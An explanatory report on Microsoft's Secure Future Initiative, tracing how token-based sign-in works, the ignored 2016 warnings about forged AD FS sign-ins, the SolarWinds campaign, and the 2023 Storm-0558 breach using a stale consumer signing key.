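# Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative after the Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard breaches

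## How Microsoft's sign-in system works and why states attack it

The Secure Future Initiative (SFI) is Microsoft's program to make its products harder to break into by changing how it designs, builds, tests and runs them. Microsoft announced it in November 2023, a few months after a Chinese espionage group that it calls Storm-0558 had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. In January 2024 the company disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group of Russia's foreign intelligence service, had been reading the email of Microsoft's leaders. The harshest public criticism came that spring, when the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US government and industry experts, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft widened the program in May 2024.

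Much of the Secure Future Initiative concerns identity, meaning the systems that decide whether a person or program may open a mailbox. Storm-0558 got in without its victims' passwords by forging the digital passes that Microsoft's services accept instead. The breach and the later repairs are hard to follow without knowing how those passes work.

### One sign-in, step by step

A foreign ministry might rent its email from Microsoft's Exchange Online service, and an official there might open her mailbox in a browser. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the sequence that such systems generally follow. The browser requests the mailbox. The mail service does not handle passwords, so it redirects the browser to a separate identity system, which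 looks up the rules for that mailbox and asks the official to prove who she is. Once she does, the identity system issues a token, which is a signed digital pass. The browser presents the token to the mail service, which checks it and opens the mailbox.

Users can prove their identity with a password alone or with multifactor authentication, which adds something else, such as a code from a phone. Multifactor authentication stops a thief who has only the password, but an attacker can use a fake website to trick a user into typing both the password and the code, then pass them on within seconds. Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication prevents this by using a credential bound to the user's device, which a fake website cannot capture and reuse.

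After sign-in, the token takes the place of the password. In the design that Galluzzo and Regenscheid call stateless, the token carries everything the mail service needs to decide whether to grant access, so the service does not contact the identity system to confirm that the token is one it issued. This suits services with very heavy traffic, but it makes a token hard to withdraw once issued, and the mail service cannot tell a good enough forgery from a real token.

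Microsoft runs two identity systems of this kind. MSA handles consumer accounts, such as a personal Outlook.com address, and dates back more than 20 years. Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, came later and handles accounts for organizations. Each organization has a tenant, a separate area in Microsoft's cloud with its own users, programs and settings. The two systems have separate keys, and a key from one should never give access to anything in the other.

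### What a token contains

A token has a header, a body and a signature. Microsoft's *Security tokens* explains that the identity system makes the signature with a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the private key produced the signature, but nobody can use the public key to produce a new signature. A token altered after signing fails the check.

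Microsoft's *Access token claims reference* lists dozens of possible fields. Six matter here, besides the official's identifier. The sample below is simplified because Microsoft's published rules cover tokens for programs that developers register with it, but not those for its own services.

| Part of the token | Sample value | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Entra ID, on behalf of the ministry | An unrelated identity system vouching for the ministry's staff |
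| Audience | Exchange Online | A token made for some other service opening the mailbox |
| Tenant | The ministry's number | A user at another organization passing as ministry staff |
| Expiry | 10:15 this morning | Use of a stolen token after that time |
| Key identifier | Key 7 | A key meant for one set of users vouching for another set |
| Signature | A long number made with key 7 | Forgery, or changes to any of the fields above |

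Tokens are deliberately short-lived. By default, most Microsoft tokens last between 60 and 90 minutes, with the exact time chosen at random so that renewals do not all arrive at once. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend an hour at most. When a token expires, the user's software normally obtains a new one in the background without the user noticing.

Several signing keys are valid at any moment, and the service uses the key identifier to choose the right public key. Microsoft publishes a common list of keys for organizations and consumer accounts, and each entry includes the issuer for which that key is valid. The service must check both that the signature matches the key and that the key may sign for the token's issuer. Software that makes only the first check will accept a valid signature from the wrong key. Exchange Online had this kind of gap, which allowed attackers in 2023 to open government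 mail with a key for consumer accounts.

Some tokens are issued to programs rather than people. An OAuth application, named after the open standard it uses, is a program that an organization registers in its tenant and grants permissions to, such as a backup tool that copies every mailbox each night. It can act for a signed-in user, limited to what that user is allowed to do, or it can act as itself, proving its identity with a stored secret or a certificate. When it acts as itself, no person signs in, so an attacker who takes over the application gets its permissions without having to pass multifactor authentication. A forgotten application is just as useful to the attacker if it still has its permissions.

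### Why a signing key is worth more than passwords

A stolen signing key gives an attacker more access than a stolen password, which opens only one account. The attacker can write a token for any user the key covers, set a new expiry time, sign it and present it to the mail service. Because no sign-in takes place, the attacker needs neither a password nor a second factor, and the identity system has no sign-in to record. Some tokens include a field recording how the user signed in, but the attacker can fill that in too. The forged tokens would keep working even if the ministry changed every password.

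For this reason, the Cyber Safety Review Board calls signing keys a cloud provider's crown jewels. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST says a stolen key makes attacks much harder to detect because the tokens it signs look legitimate.

The damage from a stolen signing key depends on how many customers it covers. Microsoft had a single key that signed tokens for all its consumer customers. Oracle's cloud requires a separate key pair for each customer, so a stolen key would expose only one. A provider can also detect forgeries by recording every token it issues and refusing any that is missing from the record. The board found that Google had rebuilt its identity system to work that way as far as possible. Some providers also add their own data to genuine tokens and raise an alarm when a token lacks it, although a careful forger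 might notice the data and copy it. The claim that a signing key is worth more than any number of passwords therefore holds for systems that check only whether a token's signature is valid, as Microsoft's system did in 2023.

Stealing a single token is a lesser theft. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Malicious software on the official's laptop could copy her token and send it to someone abroad, who could use it to open her mailbox until it expired. The remedy is to tie the token to a device or a session. In one emerging scheme, device-bound session credentials, a protected chip in the laptop creates a key pair, and the browser must show that it still has access to the chip to continue the session. A copied token is then useless on another machine. Unless the service also keeps a register of the devices it trusts, binding does less against someone with the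 signing key, who can create a token bound to their own device.

### Guarding and replacing keys

Providers protect signing keys mainly by storing them in hardware and replacing them often. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and uses them without releasing them. The identity system sends the HSM a token and receives a signature. An intruder who takes over the surrounding server may be able to request signatures during the intrusion, but cannot copy the key and use it for years afterward.

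Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require HSMs for US federal systems in the highest risk category. For the middle category, they also accept cheaper forms of isolation. One is confidential computing, in which the processor isolates part of the memory, often by encrypting it, so that the host machine's operating system cannot read the keys inside. It can be faster and less expensive than dedicated hardware, but they warn that it gives attackers more to target. The review board concedes that traditional HSMs may not work at every scale, and asks for isolated storage that releases keys as little as possible.

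Replacing keys on a schedule is called rotation. The provider starts signing with a new key, lists both public keys for a while, then removes the old one. Services should then reject anything signed with the old key, including anything signed by a thief who has a copy. The NIST draft recommends a maximum lifetime of 30 days for a key that a cloud provider uses across many customers, three months for a key that serves a single customer, and a year for a key in a system that an agency runs on its own premises. The key that Storm-0558 used in 2023 dated from 2016.

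Rotating keys can lock users out, which helps explain why a company might put it off. A program with an outdated key list will reject valid tokens, so Microsoft advises developers to refresh their copy every hour. Automation makes rotation routine. Microsoft had automated it in Entra ID but still rotated MSA keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped rotating them altogether after a major outage linked to the manual process.

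### Why an espionage service prefers the provider

Microsoft has more than one billion customers, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, and governments are among them. This concentration makes Microsoft a valuable target for spy agencies, because an intruder who can forge its sign-in tokens can choose which ministries' mail to read without getting past each ministry's own defenders. The forged tokens go to Microsoft's servers and never touch the victim's network, so the victim can see only what Microsoft's logs show.

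In the 2023 breach, the stolen key and the faulty check together could have given Storm-0558 access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. The group used them on 22 organizations and some 500 individuals. Microsoft believes it limited its targets to lower its chances of discovery.

Hackers' interest in identity systems dates back to at least 2009. Google's analysts have linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a campaign that year against Google and dozens of other companies. That group looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who worked on it, and where companies kept the keys. The board also reports a link to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security firm RSA, whose sign-in codes tens of millions of people used.

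Access that depends on one stolen key can be cut off all at once. When Microsoft invalidated the key in June 2023, Storm-0558 lost every mailbox and almost immediately fell back on phishing. If the group had broken into hundreds of accounts separately, each would have needed its own clean-up. But intelligence can be worth stealing even if it is useful only for a short time. The group had been in some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks, and the officials whose email it read included people preparing the US Secretary of State's visit to Beijing.

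### Timeline

- January 2002: Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, emails all staff telling them to choose security over new features when the two conflict.
- 2016 to 2021: Microsoft creates the consumer signing key that Storm-0558 will later use, then stops rotating consumer keys and leaves it valid.
- May and June 2023: Storm-0558 reads US government email with forged tokens until Microsoft invalidates the key.
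- November 2023 to January 2024: Microsoft launches the Secure Future Initiative, then discloses the Midnight Blizzard breach.
- April and May 2024: The Cyber Safety Review Board publishes its findings, and Microsoft expands the program.
- November 2025 to December 2026: Microsoft reports that it has moved about 95% of the virtual machines that sign Entra ID tokens to confidential computing, and a year later the program enters its fourth year.

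## From the 2002 security push to the ignored warnings of 2016 to 2020

Microsoft had tried to put security ahead of new features once before. In early 2002 it stopped writing new Windows code for two months so its engineers could look for security flaws. The campaign, called Trustworthy Computing, focused on flaws in software that customers installed on their own computers. By 2016 Microsoft was also running a large cloud business, and one of its engineers was warning colleagues that intruders could enter customers' cloud accounts by forging sign-ins.

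### The worms of 2001 and the Gates memo

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red began spreading by itself between computers running Microsoft's web server software. It infected more than 300,000 Windows machines in two weeks, according to a news report that Microsoft cites in its own history. A second worm, Nimda, followed within months, and some customers began to reconsider using the web server. Windows XP also went on sale that year, and a major flaw in one of its networking features became known a few months later, as Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) recounts.

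Microsoft already had a small team, the Secure Windows Initiative, that helped product groups review their code. Team member Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the approach worked well but could not reach enough people. He and his colleague David LeBlanc kept hearing the same questions, so they wrote the book *Writing Secure Code*. Late in 2001, the engineers behind .NET, a new platform for building programs and web services, found such worrying bugs that they paused development to train everyone and look for more. In December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates and gave him the book, which Gates read within days.

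Gates sent his memo to all full-time staff on January 15, 2002. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces it in full. Gates called Trustworthy Computing the company's highest priority and wanted computing to become as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. His reasons were partly commercial, since he expected customers to avoid .NET if they did not trust it. From the beginning, he applied the priority to every kind of software Microsoft made, including "global Web services".

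The Register's writer suspected a "PR smokescreen", noting that Microsoft had made the change Gates cited as good work, to its Outlook email program, only after years of public embarrassment. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) argued that Microsoft would have to earn trust, and that progress toward it would be harder to measure than progress on speed or features.

### Two months without new Windows code

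Steve Lipner, then Microsoft's director of security assurance, described the halt in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, published later that year. In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 Windows staff in ten full sessions in a room for roughly 950. On February 1, everyone began working on security full time. Directions on Microsoft (2002), an analyst firm's report, described a freeze on new code for February, but Lipner said the work lasted until the end of March.

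The teams began with threat models, which set out what an attacker might want from each part of Windows and how they might get it. They then reviewed code, attacked their own software and looked for features they could turn off. A developer had to sign off on every file. The teams gave top priority to the sample code that came with Windows because outside developers copied it into their own programs, even though it did not run as part of the system.

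Lipner estimated that the effort took 1,400 to 1,500 person-years, Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Exec* (2002) reported. That is consistent with 8,500 people working for two months, which is about 1,400 person-years. A finance executive had estimated the cost at $100 million, which Lipner thought was probably too low. Between March and July, the teams behind Office, the database SQL Server, the mail server Exchange and other products made similar pauses of one to two months each.

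Microsoft turned off many Windows features by default and ran others with fewer privileges. It also rebuilt the server version with a setting that made many attacks on memory errors crash the program instead of running the attacker's code. Lipner had expected this version by the end of 2002, but it came out in 2003 as Windows Server 2003.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

A halt like this came late in a product's development, when design mistakes are expensive to fix, so Microsoft spread the same work over the whole process and called the result the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner recalls that the company's leaders approved the plan in about 2004.

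*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes Microsoft's process for building secure software. When a team starts planning a product, a central security group assigns it an adviser. During design, the team draws up threat models and decides which features to leave off by default. While writing the code, it uses tools that scan for common mistakes and others that feed the program malformed input to see whether it breaks. During testing, the team carries out a concentrated security push. Two to six months before completion, the central group reviews the product itself and reports to management on whether it is ready for customers. After release, engineers study each reported flaw to find out how it got through.

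By 2005 Microsoft was making the process mandatory for any product that handled personal data, ran inside an organization or connected to a network. Almost the only products exempt were stand-alone programs such as games for small children.

The early results came from counts of security bulletins, the notices Microsoft issues when it fixes flaws. Microsoft published these comparisons in 2004:

| Product | Periods compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
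|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server | First 320 days of Windows 2000 Server and of Windows Server 2003 (serious flaws only) | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but thought it too early for firm claims, because the numbers were small and the periods short. The comparison is also limited because bulletins cover only flaws that somebody found, and Microsoft rated the severity of the Windows 2000 bulletins retroactively, as there were no official ratings when the product came out. Still, all three products improved by a wide margin, and the web server that Code Red had attacked needed only one bulletin in its first two years as part of Windows Server 2003. Critical flaws across Microsoft's products fell in 2011 to their lowest level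 in five years, according to Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up*.

James Forshaw, an outside researcher who has hunted for Windows flaws since the early years of Trustworthy Computing, wrote for its 2022 anniversary that exploitable bugs had definitely become harder to find. He added that Windows had grown more complex, which gave attackers more places to look.

### Running a service instead of shipping a product

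Customers ran the machines for a product like Windows Server 2003, while Microsoft's main job was to write safe code and issue fixes. Microsoft runs the machines for its cloud services, and it also holds the keys and watches for intruders. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, made the same distinction in 2022, though he also credited the SDL with giving Azure tools to build on.

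Threat modeling in the 2005 process would have helped the designers of a sign-in system consider a stolen key. But none of the process's steps required operators to replace an old key or remove a forgotten OAuth application. Microsoft later added a companion program, Operational Security Assurance, for running online services. The company still stopped rotating its consumer signing keys in 2021.

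### The 2014 break-up

In September 2014 Microsoft ended Trustworthy Computing as a separate group. It cut an unspecified number of the group's jobs as part of a plan to lay off 18,000 workers, and moved the security staff into its Cloud and Enterprise division and the privacy staff into its legal department.

Scott Charney, who led the group, defended the decision in Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014). He wrote that he had designed the changes himself, and that security processes made for boxed products with three-year release cycles were no longer enough. His team would remain responsible for the SDL and Operational Security Assurance across the company, but would work inside the division building the cloud.

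Christopher Budd, who had worked in security response at Microsoft for about a decade, also expected the move to help. He told Lemos (2014), in *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy*, that security staff have more influence when they join a product from the start than when they ask for changes later. He also pointed out that the separate group dated only from 2008, after most of the improvements had been made. Threatpost thought the group's expertise could spread through the company, or its experts could leave.

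In Help Net Security's *Microsoft kills off its Trustworthy Computing Group* (2014), security consultant Kai Roer said that closing a security initiative was never a good thing, but that this closure could be a great move if it really brought security into the products. He credited Microsoft with huge improvements over the decade but suspected that Trustworthy Computing had mostly been marketing and lobbying.

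Later accounts give these worries some support. Former staff of the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides what to do about reported flaws, told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, that the center had influence after the Gates memo but gradually lost it. They did not tie the decline to the reorganization. Microsoft had another reason to change its priorities in 2014, when its new chief executive, Satya Nadella, staked the company's future on catching up with Amazon in the cloud.

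### Andrew Harris and the forged sign-ins

Many organizations that moved their email to the cloud kept their own sign-in servers. Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a Microsoft product, lets an organization check its employees' identities on a server it runs and vouch for them to cloud services. The server signs a token in the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) format, and the cloud service accepts the token because the organization has configured it to trust that server's key. This arrangement is called federation.

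The signing key therefore sits on the customer's own server. An intruder who controls that server can copy the key and forge a token for anyone in the organization, much as Storm-0558 later did with a Microsoft key. Microsoft's staff understood this early. In the company's *ADFS Deep Dive* (2015), a guide for administrators, an employee called the signing certificate the bedrock of the product's security and wrote that anyone who obtained it could easily impersonate the server.

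Andrew Harris, whose account ProPublica published in June 2024, joined Microsoft in 2014 after nearly seven years at the US Defense Department. He worked on a team that responded to break-ins at the company's most sensitive customers. In 2016 he was investigating how intruders had entered the cloud accounts of a large US technology company while leaving almost no trace. After months of research, he concluded that Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) was a weak point. For customers who used AD FS, data in the cloud was only as safe as a server in their own office, even though Microsoft was telling customers that the cloud was the safest place for their data.

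Harris's manager, Nick DiCola, sent him to the response center, which declined to act. Its staff argued that an attacker would first have to cross a "security boundary" by breaking into the customer's server, and that later steps, including moving into the cloud, did not cross another. Former employees said the term had no formal definition at the time. It was already a joke among outside researchers, some of whom printed T-shirts about it. Microsoft had published a definition by 2018, but Harris's finding still fell outside it.

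Harris then went to the team responsible for sign-in products. He knew a permanent repair would take time, so he proposed that Microsoft tell customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, a feature that let employees sign in once and reach both office servers and cloud services. According to Harris, everyone agreed that the problem was serious and nobody wanted to move quickly. He said a product manager, Mark Morowczynski, gave him several reasons:

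- A public warning would alert attackers to the technique.
- Federal employees signed in with smart cards that government rules required, and without the feature those cards would not work for cloud services.
- Upsetting the government could cost Microsoft its chance at a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars.
- Signing in only once gave Microsoft an advantage over Okta, a rival whose customers had to sign in twice.

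The first two objections have some merit even apart from sales. Harris thought Microsoft could warn customers without explaining the technique, but he offered no solution to the smart-card problem that would have satisfied the federal rules. The other two objections are plainly commercial, and Harris recalled Morowczynski telling him that the choice was "a business decision, not a technical one". Morowczynski did not return ProPublica's calls.

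### Outside researchers publish the technique

In November 2017 the security company CyberArk publicly described the same method. *Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017) showed that the forged sign-ins worked on any service that accepted SAML, including Amazon's cloud, even where users had multifactor authentication. Reiner also released a tool that carried out the attack.

Reiner did not call it a vulnerability in AD FS or in SAML, because the attacker needed extensive access beforehand. The response center had taken a similar position. A CyberArk colleague told ProPublica that other researchers in a private chat group, including at least one from Microsoft, had asked what the big deal was. Reiner still considered the method dangerous because it was so hard to detect, and he advised companies to guard the server closely and replace the key regularly. The same post promoted a product CyberArk sold for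 this purpose.

Harris took the publication back to the response center and the product team, but neither changed its answer. He then approached senior managers, who sent him back to the response center. In 2018 he and a colleague worked out that a forged token would bypass multifactor authentication, and the center again declined to act. The security firm Mandiant demonstrated attacks on AD FS at a conference in March 2019, after notifying Microsoft.

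Meanwhile, Harris warned some customers himself. Matthew Fraser, then a senior technology official at the New York Police Department, confirmed to ProPublica that he and Harris had met about the weakness, and the department turned off seamless single sign-on. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020 for CrowdStrike, a competing security company. He said he raised the issue one last time in his exit interview.

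### SolarWinds

Four months later, investigators uncovered a Russian espionage campaign against the US government and many companies. The hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software. They also got in by other routes, and nearly a third of the victims had never used SolarWinds software, according to the acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Microsoft, also a victim, now calls the group Midnight Blizzard. Three years later, the same group was reading the email of Microsoft's leaders.

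Once inside some of these networks, the hackers stole signing keys and used them to forge sign-ins to cloud email. Reuters reported in February 2021, in a story carried by NDTV, that the wider campaign had hit at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Staff of Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the hackers had used forged sign-ins to steal emails from dozens of Treasury Department officials. ProPublica also names the National Institutes of Health and the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile as victims of the technique. After the attack was discovered, Microsoft advised customers to turn off seamless single sign-on in AD FS, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

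Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the company's fullest defense in his written answers to the Senate committee, *Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2021). He denied that the hackers had exploited a flaw in any Microsoft product. He wrote that they had first gained administrator privileges in the victim's own network and then exploited a weakness in SAML, an old standard that many companies supported. Microsoft had learned of the technique in 2017, when everyone else did, but had prioritized other threats because nobody had seen it used in a real attack. The hackers had used it in only 15% of the cases Microsoft knew of. Smith argued that customers could have protected themselves with basic measures such as multifactor authentication and tighter limits on administrators, or by storing the key in a hardware security module. He thought moving their sign-in systems to the cloud would have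 been better still.

Smith was on firm ground about the classification, since CyberArk had reached the same view in 2017. Locking the key in hardware was also a real remedy. Other parts of his defense are weaker:

- **When Microsoft knew.** By Harris's account, he had reported the problem internally before CyberArk published it. Wyden also put the 2015 administrators' guide to Smith, who replied only that professionals at Microsoft and elsewhere had learned of the "theory" in 2017.
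- **Whether attackers had used it.** The US National Security Agency stated in December 2020 that hackers had known and used the method since at least 2017, in an advisory that Schneier on Security's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)* quotes. Smith could fairly reply that no agency had told customers to make it a priority before then.
- **How often it mattered.** Microsoft had found about 60 victims when Smith testified, so 15% meant roughly nine. The company also acknowledged to Wyden that its programs were not set up to detect the theft of the tools behind these sign-ins, so it may have missed some cases. The Treasury was among the known ones, so a low count did not mean minor damage.

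Smith's defense also largely fails to address Harris's main complaint, because a company can reasonably decline to call something a vulnerability and still tell customers that it endangers them. Microsoft told Wyden's office that it had not warned the government because it had not seen hackers use the technique.

When ProPublica published Harris's account, Microsoft did not dispute the findings but said its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Smith testified before a House committee that afternoon and said he had not had a chance to read the article, according to Tech Policy Press' *TRANSCRIPT* of the hearing. Harris said the product team had promised him a long-term replacement in 2017. It became available in 2022.

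### How far one engineer's account goes

Other people support much of Harris's account. DiCola confirmed that he referred the finding to the response center. A colleague who consulted for the Defense Department remembered working through the attack with Harris. Three more former coworkers, who spoke anonymously, recalled his anger at the product team's decision. Harris also left public evidence, including a guarded warning about AD FS that he posted on LinkedIn in 2019, before anyone knew of the SolarWinds campaign.

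The evidence for Microsoft's motives is weaker. Harris is the only named source for what Morowczynski said about the Pentagon contract and Okta, and ProPublica published no email or memo recording those reasons. The three coworkers knew of the decision from Harris, so they can confirm what he was saying at the time but not what the product team told him. Harris also had reasons to resent Microsoft, and he works for a competitor. Microsoft chose not to dispute his account, which gives it some support, though a company may have legal or tactical reasons to avoid arguing over details.

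Two former response-center employees offer better evidence about culture, because they described general working practices. Dustin Childs said the center was so understaffed for the volume of reports that employees learned to look for ways to reach "won't fix". Nate Warfield, who worked there for four years from 2016, said Azure engineers won promotions for releasing new features, not for fixing security bugs. DiCola said the race to win the cloud market drove product decisions. All of them had left Microsoft by the time they spoke, and a few critics cannot represent a company of its size. But their accounts agree on the incentives, which would make a decision like the one Harris described more likely.

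The interviews are good evidence that Microsoft received a serious internal warning and chose not to pass it on to customers, but weaker evidence that the Pentagon contract was the deciding factor. The Cyber Safety Review Board is a stronger source for judging the company as a whole. It investigated a different breach, with Microsoft's cooperation, and concluded that the company had drifted away from the ethos of the Gates memo.

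## Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key, 2021 to 2023

Andrew Harris had warned Microsoft about intruders copying signing keys from customers' servers. In May 2023, Storm-0558 began using one of Microsoft's own signing keys to read email. Microsoft had created this consumer key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked two years later.

### A key two years past its retirement

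The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft put off the key's March 2021 retirement because of unforeseen difficulties in making its consumer key systems more secure. The same year, after the outage linked to manual rotation, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It intended to give MSA the automated rotation system that Entra ID already had, but had not done so when Storm-0558 attacked.

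Pausing a process that had just contributed to an outage was defensible as an emergency measure, but the pause lasted about two years. Microsoft also did not automatically alert the responsible teams to the age of their active consumer keys. If it had removed the key on time, a stolen copy would have been useless in 2023, no matter when the thieves took it.

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, identified the key by comparing archived copies of Microsoft's published lists of public keys. Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* dates the key's certificate to April 5, 2016, and its expiry to April 4, 2021, but the key stayed on the lists until the summer of 2023. Microsoft later described the key as inactive, which meant that its own systems no longer signed tokens with it, but services still accepted tokens that others signed with it.

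### The check that Exchange Online skipped

A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. That separation began to weaken in September 2018, when Microsoft introduced the common list of keys for developers whose programs served both kinds of customer. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company updated its documentation to explain which keys developers should accept for which accounts. It also offered developers a software library that checked whether a signature matched its key, but did not update it to check whether the key was allowed to sign for that kind of account.

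In 2022 the engineers responsible for Exchange Online switched to the common list. They assumed that the library made every necessary check, so they did not add the missing one. The sample token from the foreign ministry shows the effect. A forger holding the 2016 key could have filled it in like this:

| Part of the token | Forged value | What happened at Exchange Online |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Entra ID, on behalf of the ministry | Passed, although the key belonged to MSA |
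| Audience | Exchange Online | Passed |
| Tenant | The ministry's number | Passed |
| Expiry | Any time the forger chose | Passed |
| Key identifier | The 2016 consumer key | Passed, because the key was on the common list |
| Signature | A number made with the 2016 key | Passed, because the signature was mathematically valid |

The common list showed MSA as the issuer for the 2016 key, but the token showed Entra ID. Exchange Online could have rejected the token just by comparing the two issuers.

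Microsoft attributes the omission to the mail developers, whereas the board emphasizes that the company had not adequately updated the software kits that it and its partners used. The board's emphasis seems fairer, because if Microsoft's own engineers misunderstood what the library did, outside developers could easily have done the same.

Microsoft does not know when Storm-0558 discovered the gap, but suspects the group found it by trial and error, using test tenants. If the group already had the key in 2021, it probably could not have used it on organizations' mail until Exchange Online switched lists in 2022.

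A second flaw let the group keep renewing its access. The group used a forged token to enter Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's email, and then requested a token for Exchange Online from one of that service's internal interfaces. In a technical analysis that July, Microsoft (2023) explained that the interface would also issue a new token in exchange for one it had issued earlier. The group's scripts downloaded messages, attachments and whole conversations, mostly during office hours in China.

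### How the State Department noticed

The forged tokens left no sign-in for the identity system to record, but a log called MailItemsAccessed recorded when a program opened items in a mailbox and which program it was. Security staff at the US State Department had spent three years learning to spot unusual access to mailboxes. They listed the programs that normally opened the department's mail and wrote rules, including one called "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alarm when something deviated from the pattern.

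On June 15, 2023, the department detected odd activity in its mail systems, and the next day the Big Yellow Taxi rule produced several alerts. Staff rated the event moderate because the rule had given false alarms before and the activity could have been normal. They still contacted Microsoft that day, a Friday, and worked through the holiday weekend. By Monday they had confirmed that an intruder had entered six accounts.

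The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later recreated the email theft in a test and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided generating MailItemsAccessed log entries. CISA and the FBI wrote in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) that they knew of no other log that would have exposed the intrusion.

Microsoft supplied this log only to customers who paid for its premium tier. The State Department had bought the required G5 license, but few if any other victims had. Microsoft turned on the extra logging for them after the breach, but it could record only activity from then on. Microsoft first reported that the hackers had taken the Commerce Department's data on June 21, but logs it supplied later showed access from June 6. Commerce could not examine the full history itself because Microsoft had never collected the premium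 logs for the department's accounts. British victims also lacked these logs, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

The price of the log only partly explains why just one victim raised the alarm. The log also produced so much data that few organizations analyzed it in detail, and smaller ones would have struggled to build anything like the State Department's rules. Service to America Medals' *Gharun Lacy*, a profile from an awards program for federal employees, credits the department's head of cyber security and his team with starting work on such alerts years earlier. Still, even skilled staff could not have written the rule without the data. CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach* reported that Microsoft promised that July to give standard customers detailed records of email access at no extra charge over the coming months. Microsoft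 would also keep their logs for 180 days by default, up from 90.

### Tracing the forged tokens

Microsoft's investigators first assumed, wrongly, that malware on the victims' devices was stealing genuine tokens, a technique Storm-0558 had used before. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many British victims' devices as it could, particularly Apple mobile devices, but this did not help the investigation.

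Microsoft's analysts then compared the hackers' activity with the company's records of issued tokens and found no match, which meant the hackers were forging tokens. The analysts first suspected a stolen Entra ID key, which would have explained how the hackers got into organizations' mailboxes. On June 26 they discovered that the tokens had been signed with the 2016 consumer key. A team worked through the night, and on June 27 Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating, which brought in senior executives and the board of directors.

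The group's use of a consumer key helped the investigators. No Microsoft system signed organizations' tokens with one, so any such token was a forgery. Microsoft searched for these tokens and identified victims whose own logs were useless. It believes it found every individual the group targeted. Microsoft dated the first access to May 15, but it normally kept logs for only 30 days, and the board heard that the hackers may have started earlier.

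### What Storm-0558 took

The group entered the accounts of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The organizations included US agencies, four foreign government bodies, three think tanks and four educational institutions. The best-known victims were Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. The group also read the email of Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia.

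The largest known theft was from the State Department. Officials told lawmakers that the hackers had stolen 60,000 emails from ten of the department's accounts, according to a Senate staffer quoted in Reuters' *Chinese hackers stole 60,000 emails from US State Department in Microsoft hack* (2023). Nine of the ten account holders worked on East Asia and the Pacific. The board also reports about 60,000 emails, but the compromised State Department accounts it describes add up to 13. Neither source explains the difference, which may exist because hackers can enter an account without taking its mail.

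None of the stolen mail was classified, but it could have shown Beijing how US officials were preparing for talks with China. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breach Exposed 60,000 State Department Emails* reported that the hackers also obtained a list of all the department's email accounts. That list would stay useful for longer than the mail.

Microsoft had difficulty notifying the victims. It used text messages, emails to backup addresses and pop-up notices, and some recipients dismissed them as spam. Bacon received an email asking him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent and made the change without using its link. At first Microsoft suggested no other protective step to him, although a new password was useless against forged tokens. He learned what had happened a month later, when the FBI contacted him. The FBI eventually decided to notify every identified account owner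 itself, with help from other agencies.

### The laptop from Affirmed Networks

None of this explains how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft mainly suspects that the group got it through an earlier intrusion, which began with a company Microsoft had just bought.

In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a maker of technology for 5G mobile networks. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already targeted an Affirmed engineer for their expertise and broken into their device. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials and let the compromised device connect to its network. The hackers captured a token from the device and used it to pose as the engineer.

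Storm-0558 had access to Microsoft's corporate network from April to August 2021. It opened documents on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, apparently looking for information on identity systems and Azure management. A group with these interests would have wanted a signing key. Apart from the 2023 breach, this is the only time Microsoft knows of that Storm-0558 entered its network.

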